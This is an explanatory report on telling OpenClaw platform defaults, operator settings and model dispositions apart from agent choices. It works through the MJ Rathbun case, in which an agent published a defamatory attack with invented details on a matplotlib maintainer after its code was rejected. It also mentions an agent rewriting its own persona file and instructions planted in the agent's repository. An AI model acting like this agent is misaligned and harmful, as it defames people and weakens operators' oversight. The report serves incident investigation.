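# How to tell platform defaults from agent choices in the behaviour of AI agents

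## What an AI agent is made of, and what counts as a default or a choice

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to do tasks over many steps. It takes in a message or a web page, chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to choose the next one. People now use agents to answer email, write code and post on social networks, often without approving each step. When an agent surprises the person who runs it, the cause may be the model's own choice, a setting that came with the software, an instruction that the person wrote and forgot, or a combination of these. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, retraining the model does not fix a badly worded configuration file.

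### The parts and the people behind them

The model is the language model that produces the agent's text and tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a piece of software, for example to fetch a page. The developer is the company that trained the model. By itself, a model turns input text into output text and then stops. It has no clock, keeps no notes between runs and cannot reach a website. The harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software that supplies tools, manages context and memory, and decides when the model runs. A platform is the product or framework that ships a harness and its settings. Examples are Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source platform that appeared in November 2025 and connects a model to apps such as WhatsApp and Discord.

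The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs a particular agent. A user is anyone who sends it requests. With a personal OpenClaw agent, the operator and user are usually the same person.

Before any task or message, the model receives standing instructions called the system prompt. On OpenClaw, this prompt has several authors. According to the platform's *System prompt* documentation page, the software assembles a new prompt for every run from fixed sections and text files. The platform's maintainers wrote the fixed sections, including "Execution Bias", which contains guidance to act at once on actionable requests and continue until the work is done or blocked, and "Safety", a short reminder to avoid seeking power or bypassing oversight. The text files sit in the agent's workspace, a folder that the operator can edit. SOUL.md describes the agent's persona, AGENTS.md holds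 operating rules, USER.md describes the human, and MEMORY.md holds long-term notes. The agent writes most of its memory itself, based on what it encountered in earlier sessions. By default, the harness cuts off any workspace file after 12,000 characters, so a rule the operator wrote may never reach the model.

Nearly all of this is advisory text. A line in a persona file, for example, can make an act less likely but can't make it impossible, as blocking the required tool would. OpenClaw describes its own safety section as advisory and refers operators who want enforcement to tool permissions, command approval, and sandboxing, which confines the agent to an isolated environment.

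The last part is the surroundings, which are the websites, people and other agents whose text the model reads. On Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for OpenClaw agents, most of that text comes from strangers' agents. A post in the feed can affect the model much as an instruction would, so some operators add a rule against following instructions in other agents' posts.

### One session, from timer to post

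The files of a working agent are seldom public, but *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the files of thirteen OpenClaw agents in its appendices. The researchers, a team at Columbia University, ran the agents on Moltbook for a week. Their control agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the files that OpenClaw ships, except for HEARTBEAT.md, which the researchers wrote themselves.

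That file is named after the heartbeat, a timer in the harness that regularly prompts the agent to check for things to do. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or one hour with certain kinds of Anthropic login, as did an earlier edition of the same page. At each heartbeat, the harness sends the model a fixed message where a user's message would go. The message contains instructions to read HEARTBEAT.md if the file exists, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply with a code word if nothing needs attention. An operator can change the interval, rewrite the message, limit the heartbeat to certain hours or switch it off.

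The harness treats an empty HEARTBEAT.md differently from a missing one, which could easily mislead an investigator. If the file exists but is effectively empty, the harness skips the run. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and, in OpenClaw's words, "the model decides what to do". Two operators may both believe that they gave no heartbeat instructions, yet only the one without the file has an agent that looks for work every half hour.

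The Columbia team used a cron job, a command that a computer runs on a fixed schedule, instead of the built-in timer. They set it to run every 20 minutes, which gave about 400 sessions per agent over the week. An observer who attributed an agent's 20-minute visits to Moltbook to OpenClaw's heartbeat default would have been wrong, even though the agent's instructions used the word "heartbeat". Each time the job ran, the control agent received a one-sentence message telling it to check its Moltbook heartbeat and engage in line with its SOUL.md personality.

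The harness puts the persona file, SOUL.md, in the prompt before the model generates any text. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, states that the agent does not "choose" to read SOUL.md. The guide also describes the agent opening the file as its first action. Both can be true, because the default AGENTS.md contains an instruction to read SOUL.md at the start of every session. A log entry that shows an agent opening its persona file is therefore not evidence of self-examination.

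The default persona file in the Columbia appendix begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It allows the agent to have opinions, disagree, and find things amusing or boring, and encourages it to be resourceful before asking for help. It also advises care with emails, tweets and anything public, and asking before acting externally when in doubt. The default AGENTS.md is stricter and lists public posts under "Ask first". Yet it also urges the agent to be proactive during heartbeats, and lists more than eight hours of silence as one reason to contact the human. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote that line, so an unprompted message after a quiet day is not by itself evidence of the agent's own initiative.

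With these texts in place, the model turns to the researchers' HEARTBEAT.md. It has seven steps, under an order to do all of them in every session:

1. Check notifications and reply to comments on the agent's own posts.
2. Fetch the 25 newest posts and find three of interest.
3. Comment on them, and solve the arithmetic puzzle that Moltbook sets before it publishes a comment.
4. Upvote everything that is genuinely interesting.
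5. Follow any agent whose content has earned several upvotes.
6. Create a new post, "if inspired".
7. Save the time of the visit.

In effect, the file requires three comments per session and leaves a new post optional. If all 400 sessions ran to the end, each agent would have written about 1,200 comments, all on the researchers' orders. The requirement is also in tension with the default rule to ask before posting in public. Wilson and colleagues left that rule in the control agent's AGENTS.md, but the scheduled sessions had no person in the conversation to ask. A model can reasonably treat the operator's explicit order to comment as the permission that the rule requires. The permission for a new post is weaker, since step 6 allows one but doesn't require it.

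### Four terms, applied to the session

A default is a setting that applies because nobody changed it. An override is a setting that a person or the agent changed from the default. A disposition is a tendency the model acquired in training, such as a habit of writing long replies. An agent choice is an act that the settings allowed but did not require, that the model selected from the available alternatives, and that would have been different if the relevant reasons had been different. Calling an act a choice does not imply that the agent is conscious.

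An act is left open to an agent if no setting ordered it and the software permitted something else. Most settings are advice, so an agent can act against them. If an agent posts in public when its rule file advises against it, that act was still open to it, and the rule is evidence of what the operator or the platform maker wanted.

| Event in a session of the control agent | Source | Term |
|---|---|---|
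| The session starts 20 minutes after the last one | The researchers' cron job | Override |
| The model works under a persona with licence to have opinions | SOUL.md as shipped | Default |
| The agent comments on three posts | The researchers' HEARTBEAT.md | Override |
| It comments on these three posts and not on others in the feed | Step 2 asks only for posts of interest | Possible agent choice |
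| The comments have a recognisable length and tone | Training, under the influence of the persona file | Disposition mixed with a default |
| The agent publishes a new post | Step 6 leaves this open | Possible agent choice |

The table has "possible" in two places because a single session cannot settle the third condition, that the act depends on reasons. An agent that publishes a post about memory could have ended the session without posting, so it had an alternative. But the post depended on reasons only if a change in something that counted for or against it would have changed what the agent did. For example, the agent might have stayed silent if the feed had contained nothing about memory, or if the operator had asked for quiet. A different result on a second run would not show this, because language models generate text partly by chance.

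A single comment can also fall under several terms. The researchers fixed the number of comments, the model picked the targets, and the persona file and the model's training both shaped the wording. The reason an agent commented at all can therefore differ from the reason it commented on a particular target.

Developers' documents use "default" in another sense. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, some defaults are behaviours that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines these as "overridable starting points", the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. This report calls them intended dispositions. An investigator can open a configuration file and find the number 30, but nobody can look up a model's directness in the same way, and the specification records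 only what the company was aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, and adds that it describes the model and not the entire product. OpenAI also uses "developers" to mean people who build applications on its models, whom this report calls platform makers or operators. When someone claims that an agent "followed its default", an investigator needs to ask whose default it was and where it is recorded.

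### Patterns that persist and patterns that shift

*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes using two layers to connect an agent's behaviour to its source. The foundational computational layer gives an agent the capacity to behave, and consists of the model's architecture, memory, perception and attention, and internal representations. The behavioural modulation layer shapes how the agent expresses that capacity, through its assigned role, objectives, resources, interaction with others, and the rules of the institution or platform.

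This division lets an investigator look for the source of a behaviour by changing the prompts, roles, objectives and constraints and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. A pattern that persists suggests a foundational source, which for most purposes means the model, while one that shifts suggests a source in the modulation layer, which mostly means the settings. For example, if the control agent kept writing comments of the same length under a new persona file, that would suggest the length came from the model. If the comments shrank to one sentence, that would suggest the persona had set the length.

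This rule is a sound starting point, and it replaces a guess about the agent's character with something an investigator can try. But it is untested. Zhang and colleagues "suggest" it in a perspective article that has no experiment. It can lead an investigator to the wrong source in at least three ways.

A disposition may appear only under some settings. If someone deletes an OpenClaw agent's empty HEARTBEAT.md, the agent starts to wake up and might reorganise its owner's notes. The behaviour changed with a setting, so under the rule it counts as an effect of the setting. But no file tells the agent to reorganise notes, and a different model in the same position might do nothing. Deleting the file allowed the behaviour, and the model's disposition determined what the agent did. OpenAI describes a related problem in training, where a model can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons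 and then behave in unintended ways in unfamiliar situations. Such a tendency comes from training, even though it appears only under certain conditions.

The opposite error is also easy to make, because a stable pattern can come from a setting that nobody varied. The Columbia team varied the persona file, the model and the operating rules, but gave all thirteen agents the same HEARTBEAT.md. If every agent had left three comments per session, the pattern would have persisted across personas and models, and anyone applying the rule would have attributed it to something deep in language models. It would actually have come from steps 2 and 3 of HEARTBEAT.md, which the researchers wrote. Wilson and colleagues run some risk of this error when they infer from uniformly low rates of hedging phrases that assertiveness is a baseline property of text from language models. They may be right, but all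 thirteen agents also ran inside OpenClaw, whose fixed prompt sections the team did not vary, and nine of them had the default persona file, which allows agents to have opinions.

A third difficulty is that changing one setting can also change another. OpenClaw lets the software module for a particular model provider replace some sections of the system prompt, including "Execution Bias", and it adds guidance for OpenAI's GPT-5 family on matters such as concise output and verification. An operator who switches to a GPT-5 model from another family may therefore have changed the instructions too, even without editing any workspace files. If the agent then writes shorter posts, the operator cannot tell from a before-and-after comparison whether the cause was the new model or the new instructions.

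The layers also overlap. Zhang and colleagues place reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, in the modulation layer, together with constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles. Both methods change the model itself, and their effects can remain when an operator rewrites the persona file. Politeness learned this way would count as foundational under the persistence rule but as modulation under the list of methods. Memory also appears in both layers. For someone investigating a deployed agent, it is more useful to sort behaviours by who could change their source: an operator by editing a text file, a platform maker by releasing a new version, or a developer by training the model further.

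The rule survives these objections in a narrower form. A persistent pattern has been shown to persist only across the settings that someone varied, so the finding is worth little without a list of the settings that stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues also offer a useful question, which is what source would have to change for the behaviour to change. Sometimes there are two correct answers. In the example of the deleted heartbeat file, restoring an empty file would stop the behaviour, and using a different model might too. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one component depends on another and neither alone accounts for the result. Zhang and colleagues allow for interactions, although their short rule omits them.

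### Why "platform or agent" is often a false alternative

It is risky to ask only whether the platform or the agent did something, because the two interact and because people shape what both of them do. Somebody wrote each default and may have changed it since, even if it seems fixed because nobody involved in an incident set it.

OpenClaw's persona file has changed between editions. An earlier edition of the *SOUL.md template* has the cautions that the Columbia agents received, including the line about asking before external action when in doubt. A later edition omits that line and includes instructions to do fully what is asked and to "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for."

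Under the earlier wording, an agent was supposed to be cautious when in doubt, so an order to publish something dubious gave it reason to stop and ask. Under the later wording, the same order gives it a reason to go ahead, but it must check before publishing a post that nobody requested, even if it has no doubts. If an operator never opened the file, the agent's instructions would have depended on which release created the file.

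Other platforms make such decisions too. According to Nous Research's documentation page *Context Files*, the Hermes Agent platform creates a default SOUL.md whenever none exists and adds nothing to the prompt if the file is empty. An operator who wants an agent without a persona should therefore leave an empty file in place, because the platform will recreate the default if the file is deleted.

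Dispositions have authors in a looser sense, because developers shape them through training without fully controlling the result. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and states that its content directly shapes their behaviour through training. It also acknowledges that training may not produce what was intended, and gives the example of a rule that a model should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model that learned to follow this rule even where it did not serve the person might generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Nobody would have chosen that trait, but it would still have come from a decision that people made about training. An act that comes from a model's disposition can therefore be traced to a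 process that a developer ran, however much of the outcome the developer foresaw.

Both editions of the SOUL.md template end by inviting the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and asking it to tell the user about any change. Wilson and colleagues denied all thirteen agents permission to write to the file, to try to keep the personality from drifting. If another operator leaves that permission on, an agent might add a line about never backing down in an argument. From the next session, that line is a setting, and it will influence acts that the model might not otherwise have chosen. The agent made this override, but OpenClaw's maintainers shipped the invitation, the operator left the permission on, and the model developer's training made the wording likely.

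## Splitting an incident into acts and listing the possible explanations

Most incidents contain several acts, which can have different causes, but people tend to describe an incident in one sentence, such as "an AI agent attacked a programmer", and look for one cause. Separating the acts lets an investigator identify the causes of some acts from the record straight away and concentrate on the rest. The case of MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026, is good for practice because the target, the operator and the agent all published accounts of it.

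### The case of MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers review changes proposed by other programmers, called pull requests. Shambaugh (2026) described the incident over four blog posts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. According to the first post, coding agents had caused a surge of poor contributions, so the maintainers required all new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change.

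MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement through the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The maintainers had labelled the task "Good first issue". Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, and had spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have needed to make the change, so that a beginner could learn from it. He closed the pull request on Tuesday 10 February, citing the rule about human contributors (The Register, *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, 2026).

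The next day the agent published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces the opening, where the agent complained that Shambaugh had closed its work because he "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's own code contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and it attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition. It had also searched the web for personal information about him, and it presented invented details as fact. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, records that the agent then posted a link to the attack in the pull request's discussion, with the words "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting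 matplotlib."

The agent later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew it. Anyone reconstructing the case from press reports that week could have used those false quotations as evidence.

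The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several providers. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in science-related projects and open pull requests. The operator had also told it to schedule its own jobs for checking mentions and responding to issues, to build a website, and to blog frequently about its work. After that, the operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

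The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The sentence between these two denials reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The word "not" is probably missing, since the sentence otherwise contradicts the ones around it. An investigator should still copy the sentence exactly and mark the correction as a guess.

When the agent passed on the negative reactions, the operator replied "you should act more professional" and left it running for six more days without explaining why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator then shut the agent down and began deleting its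 virtual machine and server.

### Cutting the incident into acts

Two events are separate acts if one could have happened without the other. MJ Rathbun could have kept a blog for months without attacking anyone. It could also have attacked Shambaugh politely, or drafted the attack and waited for approval. The table applies this rule to the case.

| Act | Known instruction or setting behind it | Still open |
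|---|---|---|
| Submitting code to matplotlib | The operator's order to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests | Why the agent picked this task |
| Having a blog and posting often | The operator's order to build a website and blog frequently | The subject of each post |
| Replying without review | "you respond, dont ask me" | Whether the operator sent this about the matplotlib pull request |
| Writing in a combative tone | The persona file | Who wrote the relevant lines, and how much of the tone came from the model |
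| Researching and attacking a named person | None known | Whether the operator gave an order that nobody has published |
| Apologising | Possibly "you should act more professional" | Whether that message came before the apology |
| Leaving the agent running for six days | None; this was the operator's own conduct | Why the operator did so |

The evidence for the blog and the unreviewed replies comes from the operator, who had a motive to play down their own part. Admitting to these instructions went against that motive, so the admissions are more credible than the denials. The instruction not to ask also overrides a platform default. When an agent reports a comment and the operator answers "dont ask me", that chat message replaces the default rule to ask before posting in public. An investigator who only compared configuration files would miss the change.

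The attack itself can be split further. The operator had asked the agent to document its engagement on GitHub, so posting about the rejected pull request was close to following an order. The agent could have done that with a plain account of the rejection. No known instruction required it to make the maintainer the subject, search for his personal details or speculate about his psychology. These are possible agent choices, since the known settings left them open and the agent had alternatives. It is unclear whether they depended on reasons, such as why Shambaugh closed the request. The agent might have written the same post if he had closed it over a failed test.

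An investigator can stop splitting an incident when the parts share a cause and a remedy. For example, there is little point in treating each insult in the post as a separate act.

Skipping this step leads to arguments in which both sides are partly right. In a thread on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, one reader blamed the whole incident on a careless and obnoxious operator. Another was struck that the agent wrote the attack "on its own initiative". The first explanation fits the six days of inaction, and the second may fit the choice of target. Neither accounts for the whole incident, because no published instruction mentions attacking anyone, but the operator did order the blog and waive review.

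### The persona file and the default it grew from

The operator published the agent's SOUL.md, so an investigator can compare it with the default file that OpenClaw ships. The investigator has to use the right edition, because the default has changed over time. MJ Rathbun's file has the phrase "Then ask if you're stuck", which also appears in a longer copy of the default on a third-party site but not in the official copy of July 2026. The agent's file is therefore probably based on the longer edition, and some lines that look like the operator's work come from the default. For instance, "Have opinions" became "Have strong opinions", and the remark about a search engine with extra steps was already in the default.

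The opening of MJ Rathbun's file changed more, from the default's "You're becoming someone" to "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Several lines have no close counterpart in the default, including encouragement to swear and to be funny. The two most relevant to the attack are "Don't stand down", with an instruction not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you", and "Champion Free Speech".

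MJ Rathbun's file lacks OpenClaw's default advice to be careful in public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. Instead, its section headed "The Only Real Rule" reads "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." This gives an agent wide permission to publish, although the first prohibition surely covers a personal attack. The file therefore contains reasons for the attack and at least one against it. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

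The default file ends with an invitation for the agent to update it. This file keeps that invitation, so the agent could have rewritten its own personality without the operator telling it to.

Nobody has established who wrote "Don't stand down". In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator wrote that they could not tell "which specific model iteration introduced or modified some of these lines", and assumed that the file had drifted after the agent joined Moltbook. The operator was therefore already assuming that a model made the changes. The free-speech line, which the operator also said was possibly a result of drift, contains the misspelling "ammendment". Language models seldom misspell common words, whereas the operator's statement contains "engagment" and "rather then". The misspelling suggests that the free-speech line was written by the operator or taken from text that a person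 wrote elsewhere. "Don't stand down" contains no such error, so this argument does not apply to it.

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* is another possible source, which neither the operator nor Shambaugh considers. It recommends using the file for opinions, brevity, humour and bluntness, and offers this as the fix for an agent that sounds "bland, hedgy, or weirdly corporate". MJ Rathbun's file has a line on each of those four topics. The operator might have pasted such lines from published advice, or asked the agent to rewrite the file to follow it. Either would explain why much of the file reads like AI-written text, even if there was no gradual drift. But the guide may be newer than the incident, so this is only a possibility.

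### Shambaugh's three explanations, and how to weigh evidence

Shambaugh set out three explanations of how the attack came about and gave his odds for each:

- Autonomous operation, 75%. The agent wrote the attack without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it. The operator may have written a combative persona file, or the agent may have edited the file into that state. Shambaugh thinks the truth lies between the two and gives them no separate odds.
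- Direction by the operator, 20%. The operator told the agent to write the attack, or saw it coming and approved.
- A human posing as an agent, 5%. A person wrote the post or got it from a chatbot by hand.

For each, he listed the evidence that fits. A fact can fit one explanation perfectly and still be no reason to prefer it, because it may fit the others just as well. The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence, E, separates two explanations, A and B:

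likelihood ratio = P(E if A is true) ÷ P(E if B is true)

The updated odds of A against B are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one, while a ratio of 1 changes nothing, however striking the fact is.

Shambaugh collected the account's public GitHub actions with help from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. Shambaugh gives no likelihood ratios, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an autonomous agent had a 60% chance of producing this pattern and a person posing as one had a 2% chance, since people sleep. The ratio would be 30, which is strong evidence against a human impostor. But an agent ordered to attack Shambaugh would also work through the night, so its chance would also be about 60%. The ratio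 between the two agent explanations would be about 1, so the pattern wouldn't help show whether the agent had been ordered to attack.

Shambaugh judged the 59 hours of activity to be good evidence that the agent "was acting autonomously at the time", and wrote in the next paragraph that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack. He used "autonomously" to mean that nobody was typing each action. The word can also mean that nobody ordered the attack, and the activity record provides almost no evidence about that.

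His final odds favour autonomy over direction by 75 to 20, or 3.75 to 1, and over an impostor by 15 to 1. If someone started from even odds, all his evidence together would favour autonomy over direction by a factor of 3.75. That is modest for such a long list, and it suggests that most of the items bear on the impostor explanation. Multiplying his odds by the same evidence again would count it twice, because the 75% already includes it.

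### The evidence item by item

The next table sorts the main items by how well they distinguish between the explanations. The ratings are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see what difference that makes.

| Evidence | Autonomous or directed? | Agent or human impostor? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of regular activity | Barely separates them | Strongly favours an agent |
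| Existing blog, earlier posts, actions through GitHub's command-line tool | Does not separate them | Favours an agent |
| AI writing style, invented facts, fast work | Does not separate them | Weakly favours an agent |
| Persona file with combative lines | Somewhat favours autonomous, if genuine | Weakly favours an agent |
| Operator's denial | Barely separates them | Barely separates them |
| Apology, and no further attacks | Unclear | Barely separates them |
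| Anonymous statement after six days | Somewhat favours directed | Unclear |

Writing style is weaker evidence than it seems. Shambaugh noted the dashes, bold type, lists and uniformly serious tone of the agent's posts, and the false details in them. He also noted that the posts had straight apostrophes while the operator's statement had curly ones, which suggests that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor. All this makes it likely that a model generated the attack. But Shambaugh's impostor could have used a chatbot, which would leave the same style and false details. The apostrophes also wouldn't show whether the operator had ordered the attack. The style and the false details both follow from a model having written the text, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice.

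The persona file helps more in telling whether the agent acted on its own or was directed. An agent with "Don't stand down" in its instructions is more likely to attack unprompted than one with the default file, so the file, if genuine, makes the autonomous explanation more plausible. Shambaugh points out that the operator's version matches the one in a post on the agent's own blog, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator could upload to that blog, so the two versions are not independent evidence. An operator who had ordered the attack would also have had good reason to publish a file that seemed to explain it.

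The denial is weak evidence because guilty and innocent operators would both be likely to make it. The agent supported it in a GitHub comment quoted by Shambaugh, writing that guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and to stop wasting tokens on arguments came only after the incident. But the operator said their only response to the agent's reports of criticism was "you should act more professional". Either the operator sent more messages than the statement mentions, or the agent's comment is inaccurate. The comment may well be inaccurate, because in it the agent also wrote that it had been deployed by "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent itself.

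The absence of further attacks can support either side. Shambaugh takes it, along with the apology, as a sign that nobody was trolling. But if the persona file was enough to produce an attack, there might have been more, since the agent was submitting code to many projects. A single order from the operator would explain why there was only one. However, the backlash and the operator's rebuke may have restrained the agent afterwards, and few maintainers may have rejected its code explicitly because it was an AI. Without a record of its other rejections, the ratio could be above or below 1.

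Some items on the list are not evidence in this sense. Under the explanation that the operator directed the agent, Shambaugh notes that the operator could have sent messages during the 59 hours, but this would be true even if the operator sent none. He also mentions a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which appeared an hour or two after the story began to spread. He suspects opportunists were behind it, and a viral story could attract them whatever its cause.

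He also splits one event into two. He treats the operator's coming forward as evidence for autonomy, and the six-day wait and the anonymity as evidence for direction. An investigator should describe the event once, as an anonymous statement with a half-hearted apology after six days, and then ask how likely each kind of operator would be to make it. As a whole, the statement fits an operator with something to hide slightly better, though fear of an online mob would also explain the anonymity.

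On the impostor explanation, Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook. This base rate belongs in the prior odds, but it applies poorly to this case because posting on a forum takes far less effort than submitting code around the clock. Shambaugh adds that the figure may include people who merely prompted their agents, which would make it relevant to whether a human directed the agent instead.

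He plotted the account's activity by time of day, hoping to learn something about whoever was behind it, but he rightly discarded this evidence. Much of the activity was responses to other people, so the plot mostly reflected when American users were awake.

### Explanations missing from the list

Shambaugh's three percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for an explanation he did not think of. Setting aside 10% for "something else" would reduce them to 67.5%, 18% and 4.5%. The size of the reserve is arbitrary, but an investigator who sets one is more likely to keep looking, and in this case there are several other possible explanations.

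One is a standing permission. Suppose the agent reported that Shambaugh had closed its pull request, and the operator answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator would not have ordered an attack or seen one coming, so the case doesn't count as direction in Shambaugh's sense, but the operator would still have told the agent to respond to this particular person. Given what the operator said about their habits, such an exchange is quite likely. The operator might also have given a vaguer order. A commenter on Shambaugh's second post, "ag", suggested that nobody would have asked for a hit piece, but that the operator might have asked for an emotional response arguing against discrimination. In that case, the agent would have added the personal research to a reply it had been told to write.

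Another possible explanation is the model's disposition. Some readers on Hacker News argued that the attack followed norms the model had learned in training. One wrote that developers reinforce calling out hypocrisy and discrimination as a value, and another that angry posts about maintainers are an old tradition in open-source software. The model's disposition and the persona file may have worked together. Disposition matters for the remedy because a model with a strong habit of this kind might write a similar post even under the default file. There is little evidence to test this explanation in this case. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the underlying model as unknown, and the operator switched between models, so even a complete list would not show which one wrote the attack.

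Text from outsiders is another possible explanation. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, and strangers could write to it on GitHub. Kim Bruning, a commenter on Shambaugh's third post, reported many attempts to plant instructions for AI models in the agent's repository. These attempts became known after the story had spread, and there is no sign that anyone steered the agent towards Shambaugh beforehand. This explanation belongs on the list, but with a small probability.

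An explanation that looks new can also be a version of one already listed. Évelyne, a reader of Shambaugh's final post, argued that the operator was role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally and prompted the attack. This is the explanation that the operator directed the agent, with a motive added. More usefully, she saw a sharp change of tone between the agent's earlier posts and the attack. Unlike the 59 hours, such a change could distinguish a directed agent from an autonomous one, and anyone with the posts could try to measure it. But a switch to another model could also have changed the tone.

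### What nobody can know without the prompts

Some readers doubted that this weighing could justify the word "autonomous". Daniel Feenberg, commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Malicious AI* (2026), wrote, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." Willison thought the behaviour looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but added that it is "trivial" to prompt an agent to do such things while staying in full control.

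The objection is sound about what can be known. All the evidence here that could distinguish an autonomous agent from a directed one is either weak or came through the operator. The published persona file is also only part of what the model received. Under the default rules of January 2026, in the *AGENTS.md* file of Clawdbot (an earlier name for OpenClaw), the agent also reads its notes from that day and the day before. An order could have been in those notes, in another workspace file or in a chat message.

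Feenberg goes too far when he adds that there is "no evidence" of the agent acting without supervision. Regular activity through two or three nights is evidence that nobody was approving each step. Uncertainty about the explanations also doesn't make them equally likely, and Shambaugh expresses that uncertainty by putting direction at 20%. Full prompts would settle less than the objection implies. A complete message log containing no orders to the agent would nearly rule out direction, but it would not show whether the persona file or the model's training had contributed more.

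Shambaugh replies that the exact scenario doesn't matter, because either way the post proved that personalised defamation is "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". If the operator ordered the post, one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people, and if nobody ordered it, software attacked a human who stood in its way. The reader "ag" objects that it matters a great deal who did it, because vagueness about human involvement lets people pass off deliberate conduct as an innocent malfunction.

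The two sides are answering different questions. Someone in Shambaugh's position wants to know whether such attacks can happen and how to prepare for them. His reply is enough for that, since an attack does the same damage to a target's reputation whoever had the idea. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether the attack was an agent choice, which is what Feenberg's objection is about. Blame is a separate question, and Feenberg's view that the human should bear any blame doesn't depend on seeing the prompt.

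Shambaugh's reply also doesn't help someone who wants to prevent a repeat. Restoring the default persona file might have changed little if the operator ordered the attack, but if self-editing produced the combative lines, denying the agent write access to the file would have been an easy precaution. In a Hacker News comment that appears to be his, Shambaugh himself called emergent behaviour with little prompting worse than deliberate steering. He also asked the operator which lines the persona file had started with. An edit history could show this, but unless the operator kept a copy, it was lost when the machine was deleted.

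## Establishing which settings were in force and what had changed

An investigator needs to establish what value each setting had when the agent acted, and whether anyone had changed it shortly before. To do this, they need to copy the records before anyone shuts the agent down, edits a file or lets the software update itself, because any of these could destroy evidence such as the edit history of MJ Rathbun's persona file.

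### The records to secure

| Record | What it can settle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the model changed before the act | A short name such as "opus" can stand for different versions on different days |
| Harness version | Which defaults and faults the agent ran with | A session that is still open may run older code than the version now installed |
| Full assembled prompt | Which instructions the model received | Workspace files contain only part of it |
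| Persona and rule files, with edit history | Who wrote a line, and when | The agent may have made edits under the operator's account |
| Timer and permission settings | Whether the agent could have waited, asked or stopped | A change may not take effect until a restart |
| Memory and recent chat messages | Orders that appear in no configuration file | The agent wrote most of its memory itself |
| Tool logs | What the agent did and what came back | A technical error can look like a decision |

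The full prompt that the harness assembled for that run is the most valuable of these and is easy to lose. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, an option added on 16 April 2026 logs complete requests and responses, but it only helps if someone switched it on before the incident.

A configuration file is weaker evidence, because the agent may have been running under different settings. The changelog contains several examples from March and April 2026. Before 10 March, Claude Code could lose the effort level a user had set at launch when it saved unrelated settings. That day's release also began hiding comments in CLAUDE.md, the user's rule file, when the harness loads the file automatically, so a rule inside a comment would no longer have reached the model that way. Before 9 April, permissions that an administrator had removed stayed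 active until the program restarted. Before 10 April, one launch option could make a cleanup routine delete logs of conversations older than 30 days, whatever retention period the user had chosen.

For each setting, the investigator should record its value, the default at the time, who last changed the setting and when. The investigator should also record when that default took effect, because an operator may truthfully say "I changed nothing" even though the platform changed the default last week.

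The same setting can also be changed in several ways. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, explained that users can set the effort level in a settings file, with a typed command, or with the keyword ULTRATHINK, which raises it for a single turn. A turn may therefore have run at high effort even if the settings file contains "medium".

### Three changes to Claude Code

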